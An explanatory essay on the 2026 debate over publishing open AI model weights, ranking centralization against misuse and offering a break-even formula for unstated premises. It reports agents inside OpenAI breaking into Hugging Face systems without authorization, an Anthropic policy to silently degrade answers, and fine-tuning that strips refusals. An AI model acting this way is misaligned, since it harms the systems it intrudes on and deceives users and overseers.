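# How public arguments over open-weight AI release rank centralization against misuse

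## Open weights and the two kinds of harm people fear

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on the computers of its developer or a partner, and others use it through a service that the operator can monitor or withdraw. Meta helped popularize open-weight models by releasing its Llama language model in 2023, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Companies, researchers and governments have since argued about whether developers should publish the weights of their most powerful systems.

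People in this argument fear two kinds of harm. Centralization harm comes from a few people or organizations controlling advanced AI, and ranges from dependence on a single supplier to entrenched tyranny. Misuse harm comes from people deliberately using AI to do damage, and ranges from fraud to attacks that kill thousands. Publishing a model's weights gives power to many people, including dangerous ones, while keeping the weights private leaves that power with whoever runs the servers. A person's view on release may therefore depend on which outcome they think is worse, though most writers on the subject never say which they think it is.

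### What a developer publishes

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and most of what the model has learned is stored in them. Training a leading model takes a great deal of money and computing power. Running it takes far less, so a person who downloads the weights gets the product of the training without paying for it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, classifies a model as open or not based on whether its weights are available.

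Developers who publish a model's weights often keep its training data and code private. "Open-weight" is therefore a more exact term than "open-source", which in software means that outsiders can study and rebuild the whole program. The weights matter most in arguments about risk because other people need them to adapt the model to a new purpose.

The dispute centres on three properties of published weights. The first is that nobody can recall the copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open models have "no undo button" because people can copy the file and pass it on indefinitely, whatever the developer later learns about it. By contrast, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, withdrew two closed models in June 2026. The US Commerce Department had told the company that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use Claude Mythos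 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer in the world, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Both sides can cite this episode, because it shows that a developer can pull a dangerous closed model and that a government can, with one letter, take a tool away from everybody who relies on it.

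The developer also cannot monitor what people do with the copies. A company that runs a closed model can inspect the requests that reach its servers and suspend a customer who wants help with a crime. Someone who runs the weights on private hardware sends the developer nothing. Oversight then depends, as CSET points out, on how open users are about their own work, and criminals will not disclose theirs. Some monitoring is still possible because the largest open models need expensive machines, which many customers rent from a hosting company that could watch for abuse. A determined group with its own hardware would still escape notice.

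Finally, users can remove the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, but anyone who holds the weights can undo the refusals by training the model further on new data, which is called fine-tuning. Özcan and colleagues say this takes minimal money and effort. They add that well-meaning users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for ordinary work, and that standard tests often miss the change. People also find wordings that get round the safeguards of closed models, but the operator can fix the gap or close the account. Licences do little to help. Meta's licence forbade military use, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

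### Who would hold the power

"Centralization" covers at least four situations, which differ in who ends up in control.

The mildest form of centralization is a market where a few companies sell the best models, set the prices and decide who may buy. A commentary in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never have the money to build such models themselves, and that many cannot afford to depend entirely on expensive proprietary ones. This is a familiar problem, and competition law exists to deal with it.

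A company, or a faction inside a company or an army, might instead use AI to seize political power. Coup plotters have always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate. A group in sole control of sufficiently capable AI might need far fewer of them. Nobody has seized power this way, so arguments about the risk rest on reasoning about incentives and abilities.

The home government could also use AI to do harm, by watching and punishing its own citizens at a scale that human police could never manage. The June directive to Anthropic showed that a government has a means of controlling closed models that it lacks for copies on private machines, though the directive was not itself an act of such repression.

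Openness may increase the danger from a foreign authoritarian state. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, describes China's distribution of open weights as a deliberate strategy to make the world dependent. The two chairmen compare it to the spread of Huawei equipment, which small American carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked, until Congress had to pay for its removal. The commentary in Just Security starts from a similar worry about Chinese influence and argues for more American openness, on the grounds that shutting down American open-weight development would steer the world's users towards Chinese models. However, nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy that runs on an American server, so any dependence would have to come from the need for later versions or the cost of switching.

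A claim that open weights prevent concentration of power is therefore incomplete unless the writer specifies whose power. For example, releasing the weights of a strong Chinese model weakens the power of American vendors but may strengthen Beijing's.

### What people might do with a model

Misuse varies as widely, and is simplest to divide by scale. Fraud is at the low end. CSET lists scams, along with disinformation and fake intimate images, among the things people can do with open models. Each act hurts a limited number of victims, and banks and courts can repair some of the damage.

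Cyberattacks span a broad middle range of severity, from the theft of one firm's records to the shutdown of a hospital network. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was adept at finding weaknesses in software, and that the company strictly limited who could use it. A developer could not restrict access this way to an equally skilled model with open weights.

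A biological attack with mass casualties, in which a model helps someone make or spread a pathogen, ranks highest among the feared misuses. Such an attack could keep killing after the attacker stops, because disease spreads by itself. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet witnessed widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but warned against taking that as evidence of safety. The warning is fair, although the absence of cases isn't evidence of danger either.

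A June 2026 draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to killing or badly injuring over 50 people, or to destroying property worth over $1 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the definition covers such harm only when a model helps to develop a weapon of mass destruction, conducts a cyberattack, or takes harmful action on its own without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes ordinary fraud, however large the losses.

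Centralization and misuse each cover a range of harms. Centralization ranges from overpriced subscriptions to tyranny, and misuse from phishing emails to engineered pandemics. It is easy to rank the worst harms of one kind above the mildest of the other, but hard to rank tyranny against an engineered pandemic.

The last route in the draft bill, harmful action by the model itself, is neither misuse nor centralization. It is loss of control, meaning harm from AI systems that act against human intentions. ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* describes a letter in which ten House members told their leaders about an example. Hundreds of test agents inside OpenAI had organised themselves and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human authorization. This was not misuse, because no criminal gave the order, or centralization,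 because no person or state gained power by it. The agents ran inside a lab, so keeping weights private does not fully protect against this kind of harm. Releasing them would limit the response, however, because a lab can shut down its own agents but not copies on strangers' machines.

### Severity, probability and reversibility

People can give different answers about which is "worst" among a cold, a broken leg and a lost front tooth without disagreeing about any fact. The cold is by far the most probable. The broken leg is the most severe, with pain, perhaps surgery and weeks off work, but bone heals. The lost tooth causes less trouble than the broken leg, but it never grows back.

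Arguments about AI often blur the difference between how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. CSET quotes Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and defender of open models, as saying that the short-term societal dangers of proprietary AI were "considerably higher than any imagined catastrophe" from misuse of open-source systems. This could mean that the dangers of proprietary AI are worse or that they are more likely. The difference matters for policy because the worst outcome isn't always the one that deserves the most concern. Suppose someone thinks a dictatorship would be twice as bad as a pandemic but one-tenth as likely. Multiplying severity by probability, that person should worry five times as much about the pandemic.

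Reversibility matters for both the release decision and the harms people fear. Publishing weights is irreversible, while withholding them leaves a developer free to publish later, which is a reason to wait. Misuse can cause harm that is repairable, such as fraud losses that a bank can refund, or permanent, such as deaths. Populations have overthrown dictators, though perhaps none would overthrow one whose police were machines.

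### Four camps

Open-weight advocates, including the companies behind a July 2026 industry letter, mostly fear that a few actors will control AI, and they want developers to remain free to publish model weights. Frontier labs, which train the most capable models, keep their best weights private and cite misuse and authoritarian rivals, as Anthropic did in its reply to the letter. Writers who favour defensive acceleration, or d/acc, want to speed up technologies that protect people without central control, so that society can avoid choosing between centralization and misuse. Many safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause catastrophe, want evidence that the strongest models are safe before anyone publishes them.

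The camps overlap considerably. OpenAI and Google both publish open-weight models but offer their most capable ones only through controlled services. An August 2026 commentary in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have the same duties to reduce risk as everyone else. David Evan Harris, whom CSET quotes as an opponent of opening models, also thinks it is important that no single entity act as gatekeeper to AI.

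### The position in late 2026

Open models trail the best closed ones, but the lag is hard to measure in months. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated it in 2024 at 5 to 22 months depending on the task, and Özcan and colleagues judged a year later that the gap had narrowed. A more recent example is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled on 17 July 2026, promising the full weights by 27 July. In Moonshot's own tests, as summarised by Scientific American, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but lost to Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, to GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's customers already had Fable 5 when the Commerce directive arrived on 12 June, so even on Moonshot's figures the lag was at least five weeks. It is probably longer, because developers choose which tests to publish.

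Chinese companies lead in open weights. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba are the best known, and the three most-used models in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in Hindustan Times. One marketplace is a narrow sample, but the House Homeland Security Committee also concluded that the United States lacks an open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want. American open-weight models include Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron. US export controls are part of the explanation, because they limit the chips Chinese labs can buy, and a lab that publishes its weights can let other companies serve its users on their own computers.

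Federal policy puts no general restriction on publishing weights. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for government review of the most advanced models before release. On 4 August officials told American AI companies in a closed meeting that the programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to unnamed sources quoted in The Straits Times. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three sources who said the exemption covered open models in general. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that relays American press coverage, adds that exempt models might face review later if their abilities jump. The White House had not yet published the framework when these stories appeared, so the evidence for the exemption is consistent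 but anonymous reporting. The exemption also has only a modest practical effect, because the programme doesn't require anyone to submit a model and officials can download published weights to test them.

A House subcommittee passed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 1 September 2026, sending it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill still needs several more votes to become law. According to the announcement, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026), the bill would have the Commerce Department promote American open models and publish assessments of models from foreign adversaries. These assessments would cover the models' safeguards against misuse and any help they give with chemical, biological or nuclear threats. The measures described in the announcement would not stop anyone from publishing weights.

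Washington's actions have mostly targeted China. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that a Homeland Security order excludes DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, and that the two House chairmen want to extend the ban to all Chinese-developed models in federal systems. They also propose a national initiative to build American open-weight models, so they object more to who publishes the weights than to publication itself. The administration has discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models but has not settled on a rule. In November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips through data centres abroad.

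Broader safety rules are still pending in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would make developers of the most capable models publish plans for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was reworking the bill in November and might proceed without Obernolte. Democrats won both chambers that month and take control in January 2027, when any bill the outgoing Congress has not passed will lapse.

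## How to find the ranking an argument leaves unstated

Suppose a columnist writes that publishing a model's weights will stop a few companies from controlling AI, and concludes that the developer should publish them. The conclusion doesn't follow, because publication might also help somebody make a weapon, and the columnist hasn't explained why preventing corporate control matters more. The argument needs a further premise, such as "publication would prevent more harm from corporate control than it would cause through misuse".

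Everyday arguments often have gaps like this. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, a Humane Society coordinator wanted an organizer of dog fights to go to prison because the usual minor penalties were not enough of a deterrent. The coordinator left unstated that penalties ought to deter, which is a value judgement, and that prison deters better, which is a factual claim. A person could accept either and reject the other.

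The columnist's missing premise also mixes values with facts. The harm that publication prevents depends on how bad corporate control would be and on how much publication reduces the chance of it. Only the first belongs in a severity ranking, so a reader has to separate the two.

### Five steps

A reader can work through any argument about release in the same order:

1. Name the policy the writer recommends and the alternative they reject.
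2. List the harms the writer mentions and the ones they leave out.
3. Note any probabilities, and whether they describe the risk with release, the risk without it, or the difference.
4. Supply the weakest premise that would make the conclusion follow.
5. Work out how many times worse than the misuse outcome the centralization outcome must be for that premise to hold.

Naming the alternative matters because a writer who prefers release to a ban may prefer safety testing to both. The list of harms matters too, since comparing tyranny with fraud doesn't show how a writer ranks tyranny against a pandemic. The last step uses a little algebra to produce a number.

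### The break-even ratio

This comparison uses one misuse catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, with severity Sm, and one centralization catastrophe, entrenched tyranny, with severity Sc. Release raises the probability of the misuse catastrophe by dm and lowers the probability of tyranny by dc. It also brings ordinary benefits, such as cheaper software and easier research, with a total value of B. Sm, Sc and B must all use the same unit, such as lives or money.

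The expected harm from a risk is its probability multiplied by its severity. Release therefore adds dm·Sm of expected harm from misuse. In return it removes dc·Sc of expected harm from tyranny and delivers B. Release is the better policy when

dc·Sc + B > dm·Sm

If dc is positive, dividing both sides by Sm and rearranging gives

Sc/Sm > (dm − B/Sm) / dc

The left side is the severity ratio, or how many times worse tyranny is than the misuse catastrophe. The right side is the break-even ratio, the severity ratio at which releasing and restricting the model are equally good.

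Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Outcome | Probability if released | Probability if restricted | Effect of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse catastrophe | 2% | 1% | adds 1 percentage point |
| Entrenched tyranny | 1.5% | 2% | removes 0.5 percentage points |

If we ignore ordinary benefits, the break-even ratio is 0.01 / 0.005, which is 2. Release raises the probability of a misuse catastrophe by twice as much as it lowers the probability of tyranny, so it is worthwhile only if tyranny is more than twice as bad as a misuse catastrophe.

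Now suppose B/Sm is 0.004, which means that if the misuse catastrophe would kill a million people, the ordinary benefits of release are worth as much as saving 4,000 lives. The break-even ratio becomes (0.01 − 0.004) / 0.005, which is 1.2. If B/Sm were above 0.01, the benefits alone would outweigh the added misuse risk, and release would be better no matter how mild the tyranny was.

The formula uses only the changes in probability. Warning that a misuse catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening is therefore not enough, because the chance might be 1.9% without the release. The relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and models already make possible. Small disagreements about these changes can greatly alter the break-even ratio. If release lowered the probability of tyranny only to 1.9%, instead of 1.5%, the ratio without ordinary benefits would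 rise from 2 to 10.

Knowing which outcome somebody thinks is worse therefore doesn't tell us which policy they should favour. Suppose Ana and Ben both accept the numbers in the table and ignore ordinary benefits. Ana thinks tyranny is 1.5 times as bad as the misuse catastrophe, and Ben thinks it is three times as bad. Both think tyranny is worse, but Ana should restrict the model and Ben should release it. If Ana then learns that B/Sm is 0.004, she should switch to release, even though her view of tyranny hasn't changed.

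Someone who thinks misuse is worse than tyranny could still support release. If release cut the probability of tyranny from 2% to 0.5%, the break-even ratio would be about 0.67, so a person who thought tyranny was 0.8 times as bad as the misuse catastrophe should publish the weights.

In some cases the conclusion doesn't depend on how the two catastrophes are ranked. If release makes both less likely and its ordinary benefits aren't negative, release is the better policy however severe each catastrophe would be. A claim that one policy lowers both harms is a dominance claim, and the dispute over it is about evidence. If release makes both catastrophes more likely, the only case for it is that B exceeds the two added harms combined. The severities still affect that total, but release doesn't trade one harm for the other. If release has no effect on tyranny, dc is zero and the severity of tyranny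 doesn't affect the comparison.

The formula simplifies the real choice. It treats tyranny as a single outcome, although release might weaken a domestic monopolist while strengthening a foreign army. A careful reader would give each of these effects its own term and add another for loss of control. The formula also leaves out the value of being able to publish later. It assumes that people should multiply probabilities by severities, so someone who believes that we must never risk a pandemic, whatever the odds, would reject the calculation.

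### Break-even analysis in regulation

Regulators face a similar problem when they can't put a price on something that matters. Executive Order 12866 told US agencies to assess costs and benefits while recognizing that some are difficult to quantify. The White House (2023) quoted that instruction when it explained its revised guidance on regulatory analysis, which it has since rescinded. An agency that has priced most of a rule's effects can ask how much the rest would have to be worth to change the decision.

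Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022) adapts an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A project would produce $60 million in benefits and cost $55 million, but it would also kill a thousand sea otters. The surplus is $5 million, or $5,000 per otter, so anyone who opposes the project because of the otters must value each one at $5,000 or more. Officials may not know what an otter is worth, but they can discuss whether it is worth that much.

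The sea otters correspond to the severity ratio in the argument over open weights. The otter calculation starts from known quantities, but nobody has measured how much publishing a model changes the probability of tyranny, so a break-even ratio for AI release is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. It is mainly useful for showing what someone with given beliefs about the probabilities would also have to believe about severity.

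### What a recommendation reveals

Economists often infer what people value from what they choose, an approach called revealed preference. If apples and pears cost the same and a shopper buys apples, the shopper probably prefers apples. The inference is weaker when people choose between risks, because the choice also depends on what they expect to happen. A homeowner who buys flood insurance might think a flood would be ruinous or that one is likely.

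A recommendation about open weights is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a writer accepts the probabilities in the table, ignores ordinary benefits and recommends release. We can infer that the writer's severity ratio is above 2, but not whether it is 3 or 300. If the writer recommends restriction, the ratio is below 2, but the writer may still think tyranny is worse than misuse.

If the writer gives no probabilities, we can infer even less. One supporter of release might think tyranny is five times as bad as the misuse catastrophe and that release adds four times as much misuse risk as it removes tyranny risk. Another might think tyranny is half as bad as the misuse catastrophe but that release removes four times as much tyranny risk as it adds misuse risk. Both reason consistently and support release, but they disagree about which outcome is worse.

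A recommendation may also reflect self-interest. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei rejected accusations that his company was protecting its closed-model business from competition.

A reader can reach one of three results. The ranking is stated if the writer compares the severity of the outcomes in their own words. It is inferred if the writer's probabilities and recommendation together limit the severity ratio. Otherwise it is undetermined, which will be the most common result because most writers on open weights give no probabilities.

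### Which premise to supply

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to choose a missing premise. Hardly any real argument is complete by the standards of formal logic. In the samples Hitchcock reports in *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in 6% of arguments from scholarly books and 7.7% of arguments from calls to radio phone-in shows.

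Many premises can fill the same gap in an argument. Hitchcock discusses the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is already legal. The missing premise could be that any recreational drug no more dangerous than a legal one should be legal. It could also be that anything no more dangerous than a legal activity should be legal. This broader premise would imply that driving without a seat belt should be legal, because it is no more dangerous than hang gliding, which is legal. It would be unfair to attribute the broader premise to the speaker, who was only talking about drugs.

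The columnist's argument about AI has the same problem. "Concentrated power is the worst thing that can happen" would supply the missing premise, but it commits the columnist to far more than the conclusion requires. A reader could instead add a much weaker premise, "if publication stops a few companies from controlling AI, the developer should publish". Govier points out in *The Problem of Missing Premises* that a reader can always add a premise of this kind, but it never helps because it just repeats the inference.

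Govier also warns against too much charity. Readers who want to be fair tend to rebuild an argument in the form they find most convincing, which may not be what the writer meant. In *Enthymemes* (2010), a paper about arguments with missing parts, Paglieri and Woods likewise give more weight to parsimony than to charity. For release arguments, parsimony means attributing to the writer the smallest severity ratio that supports the conclusion. With the numbers in the table, the unstated premise is then "tyranny is more than twice as bad".

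The writer may not believe even the smallest sufficient premise. *What is an Assumption?* (Delin, Chittleborough and Delin, 1994) takes up the philosopher Robert Ennis's distinction between assumptions a person uses in forming an argument and assumptions an analyst thinks the argument needs to be sound. A break-even ratio describes what an argument needs. To show that the writer used it, a reader needs other evidence, such as the writer's earlier essays. Helgesson makes the related point that identifying implicit assumptions in a text requires attention to the author's intentions.

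Sometimes a writer has not ranked the two risks at all. Delin and colleagues suggest that many assumptions are failures to consider a possibility. A person boiling an egg, for example, never considers that the stove might turn into a wombat. A columnist who ignores engineered pandemics may likewise never have thought about them, or may have judged them less serious than corporate control.

Telling people they are making an assumption may not help them find it. In an informal experiment in 1967, Delin asked two groups of 15 students to connect nine dots with four straight lines, which is possible only if the lines extend beyond the square of dots. After a minute, he told one group that a false assumption was blocking them. That group's average solution time was almost the same as the other's. The experiment was small and concerned a puzzle, but it gives some reason to doubt that writers could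 readily report their ranking if we asked them.

Hitchcock has a deeper objection to the search for missing premises. When we reason privately, he writes, we are not aware of leaving a premise out, and in most cases none is missing. He thinks we should ask instead whether the argument relies on a general rule that holds up. He may be right, but we can still use the break-even ratio if we treat it as a test of the argument. It measures how bad tyranny must be for the columnist's reasoning to work, even if the columnist has never thought about the question.

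### Clues in the wording

When a writer gives no numbers, a reader has to rely on wording. Two texts from July 2026 show how much a reader can learn this way: the industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and the reply Amodei wrote for Anthropic three days later.

Words like "primary" and "secondary" don't necessarily rank concerns by severity, though they are easy to read that way. Amodei's "primary" concern is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful AI than the United States has. His "secondary" concern is that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they might not act as people intend. He may call the first concern primary because the outcome is worse, because it is more likely, or because the government he is addressing can do more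 about it. He calls both concerns "nightmare scenarios". Even if "primary" did mean "worse", it wouldn't show how he ranks misuse alone, because his secondary concern also includes loss of control.

The word "permanent" is better evidence of how severe a writer considers a harm, because an outcome that never ends does more damage than a similar one that ends. Amodei, for example, fears that authoritarian states could achieve permanent military superiority. But a writer who calls one harm permanent hasn't said that the other is temporary, and deaths in a pandemic are also permanent.

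Writers often compare the worst case of the harm they fear with a typical case of the harm they're willing to accept, so we can't tell how they would rank the two worst cases. We can't tell from the industry letter either, because its signatories discuss only milder harms on both sides. They warn of having only a few providers, weak competition and "single points of failure", and they mention cyberattackers, but they don't mention tyranny or biological attack.

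A position on the burden of proof can also look like a ranking. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and warn against "premature restrictions". They might think misuse is a minor problem, or they might think it would be terrible but want evidence that open models make it more likely. Either way, the demand has a large effect on the calculation. A person who counts no misuse risk until somebody demonstrates it has set dm to zero, so the break-even ratio is zero or less, and any reduction in the risk of tyranny is enough to justify release. A person who requires a developer to demonstrate safety first treats dm as large until tests show otherwise.

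Another clue is whom the writer presents as dangerous. The signatories worry about technology in the hands of a few providers, while Amodei worries about authoritarian governments and names the Chinese Communist Party as the most capable threat. Both fear concentrated power, but held by different people. The choice of threat may depend on the audience, since a letter meant to influence Washington will emphasize dangers that Washington already cares about.

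An argument's silence about a risk is the weakest clue to its ranking, particularly in a joint statement. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies among the industry letter's signatories. A letter that so many companies can sign leaves out whatever they disagree about, and they may not agree on how tyranny compares with a pandemic.

Even an explicit ranking needs checking against the rest of the argument. Delin and colleagues imagine a manager who says that a new engineer is as likely to be a woman as a man, and then discusses the job as if only men would apply. The statement is sincere but has no effect on the manager's reasoning. A writer could similarly say that tyranny is the worst outcome and then base every recommendation on preventing misuse.

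### Is the 2026 dispute about severity?

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, interprets the 2026 dispute over open weights as a disagreement over which failure is worse, not over facts. If that is right, the two sides should roughly agree about how release changes the probability of each harm but differ about how severe those harms are relative to each other. We can check this against the industry letter and Anthropic's reply.

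The two sides disagree less about policy than the dispute suggests. Both the signatories and Amodei oppose a ban on open weights. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, along with limits on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The signatories also favour rigorous evaluation, but do not ask the government to require it before release. Amodei's alternative to their policy is therefore a mandatory test that some models might fail.

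They do disagree about facts. The signatories argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that open models help many teams find and fix weaknesses. Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. He worries, for example, that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He argues that defending against the virus would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated Covid-19 vaccines. They therefore disagree about the size of dm, and perhaps about whether it is positive or negative.

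They also disagree about safeguards. The signatories expect a broad community of researchers to develop better protections if it can examine the weights, but Amodei doubts that open weights necessarily make this easier. Both positions are predictions rather than value judgments, so someone could test them without deciding whether tyranny is worse than a pandemic. Amodei writes that pre-release testing should settle such questions.

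The Alliance's reading has slightly more support on centralization, because the two sides emphasize different forms of it. The signatories believe that open weights spread power among companies. Amodei agrees that they strengthen competition, at least for some uses, but says that whether authoritarian governments' models have open weights is "irrelevant" to his primary concern. In the formula, he thinks dc is close to zero for the form of tyranny he fears most. If that tyranny were ten times worse, he would have a stronger reason to restrict chip sales but no reason to publish or withhold a model's weights, so his apparent ranking can't explain his position on release.

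The Alliance cites Willison's post to support its claim that the dispute is over which risk deserves the most weight, but Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, doesn't describe it that way. He summarizes the letter as an attempt to counter any government instinct to limit open models over safety, and notes that Anthropic didn't sign it. He then turns to *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement in which 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. That statement is about the speed of development, not who should hold the weights.

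Amodei and the signatories could also disagree about severity, as well as about the facts. If tests established how much a particular open model would help someone make a biological weapon, and both sides accepted the result and agreed about the effect on competition and political power, they might still disagree about publishing the weights. A difference in how they value the outcomes would then be a much more plausible explanation. In July 2026 they had not reached that agreement on the facts, and neither text includes a probability.

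## Open-weight advocates: concentrated control as the greater danger

Advocates of open weights often call concentrated control a bigger danger than misuse. Some may mean that tyranny would be worse than a misuse catastrophe, which is a claim about severity. Others may be making a claim about probability, either that serious misuse is unlikely or that criminals will have capable AI whether or not anybody publishes another model.

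### A letter about markets

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared the industry letter on 24 July 2026 in his first post on X. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* that Washington was then debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Kimi K3. The letter had 25 signatories that day, with neither OpenAI nor Anthropic among them. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic. OpenAI and Google could sign while keeping their best models closed because the signatories ask the government not to restrict open weights and don't ask any company to publish them.

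The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They write that a developer loses control of the weights once it publishes them, and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still consider prohibition the wrong response. They may be right, but a developer that can't take a model back has a good reason to test it before release, and a government could require the tests without banning open weights. The signatories favour testing but don't say what should happen to a model that does badly.

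The signatories' phrase "single points of failure" comes from engineering, where it means a part whose breakdown stops the whole system. They argue that closed models can suffer break-ins, misuse or failures that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of these models makes this worse. They worry more about what might go wrong at a company everyone depends on than about what the company might do with its power. They therefore object to concentration partly because they think it increases misuse, which is a factual claim and doesn't rank one harm above the other.

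Most of the letter is about money and choice. Open weights let a start-up or a university use advanced AI without paying top prices for every task, and they let customers avoid depending on one supplier. Microsoft and the other signatories warn of the economic gains from AI being "concentrated in a few hands".

In the break-even formula, these advantages mostly belong in B, the ordinary benefits. If release adds one percentage point to the chance of a pandemic that would kill a million people, it is justified if its benefits are worth more than saving 10,000 lives. Someone who expects AI to transform hospitals and farms could easily believe the benefits are that large, and could sign the letter without any opinion about tyranny. The letter's ranking of centralization against misuse is undetermined, and its argument doesn't depend on one.

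A commentary from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expresses a similar worry in more political language. *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns of an "overconcentration of power" if a few closed developers dominate, giving as examples regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules in their own favour, and policies that keep out new competitors. It also describes restrictive policy as the greatest single potential threat to American leadership in AI. That ranking covers only threats to leadership, so it does not show how the writer would compare tyranny with a pandemic.

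### Advocates who fear political control

In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) asks readers to imagine a dissident in Iran, India or Thailand who has one night to plan a protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, and a government can later demand them. A model running on her own laptop sends nothing to anyone. Closed services also tend to require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people. Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which trains activists to use AI, and has seen them build online museums for political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet goes down.

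He fears the power of states, and some of these countries are already tyrannies. Release can't lower the probability of a tyranny that already exists, but it might weaken the regime or shorten its rule, which the formula could count as reducing the severity. The police can also download the model, so the gain depends on whether it helps a handful of protesters more than it helps a ministry that may already have its own AI.

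Gladstein writes that the death of open weights would be "a catastrophe for human rights, journalism, and democracy". This is a strong claim about severity, but it doesn't rank that outcome against any other. His dissident needs a private assistant that can draft plans and write software, which doesn't require the most dangerous models. A government could leave such assistants alone while restricting a model that was unusually good at designing viruses. Gladstein thinks the models that fit on a phone are still too weak for the assistants activists need, so his argument requires fairly capable open models, but not necessarily the most capable ones.

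Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, also fears concentrated power, but in the hands of private laboratories. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks, biological weapons and other "civilizational dangers". He considers it critical to keep powerful systems from bad actors, but calls the distribution of power "just as important". Taken literally, this makes the two problems equally important but not necessarily equally severe, since one could be worse and the other more likely.

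Konwinski's main example is an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed it after researchers complained. Konwinski objected to the company's assumption that the decision was its to make. This is a political objection about who has the right to govern a technology, but the outcome he describes, in which scientists need a company's permission to work on the best AI, would be bad but far less severe than secret police.

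Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, worries about both companies and governments. He expects superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities, within the next few years and wants everyone to have access to it. He made the argument in the Wall Street Journal in July 2026 and at greater length on 10 August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Concentrating AI Power in a Few Companies Is 'Dangerous'* quotes the Journal version, in which he wrote that the idea that extreme concentration is the only safe path "seems dangerous". In August he wrote that it "seems inherently problematic". The edit is small, but it makes the claim harder to compare with claims about other dangers.

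The headline of Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) gave his view as "AI's biggest risk is one entity with too much control". Zuckerberg's own claim is narrower. In a passage on existential risk, he writes that releasing capable models carries risks but that "the most dangerous scenario from this perspective" would be leading labs keeping powerful models for themselves. "This perspective" refers to humanity's ability to stay in control of AI. A lab that keeps its models to itself might develop a single superintelligence that no other system could check. He is comparing release and hoarding only as routes to loss of control, and the comparison doesn't cover misuse, such as a terrorist causing a pandemic.

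Zuckerberg proposes many competing AI systems, with most of their computing power working for ordinary people, as the remedy both for monopoly and for humans losing control of AI. Platformer, a technology newsletter, complained that he sees the danger as somebody else monopolizing AI, not humans losing control of it. That isn't quite fair, because he discusses at length how people could keep control of AI that improves itself.

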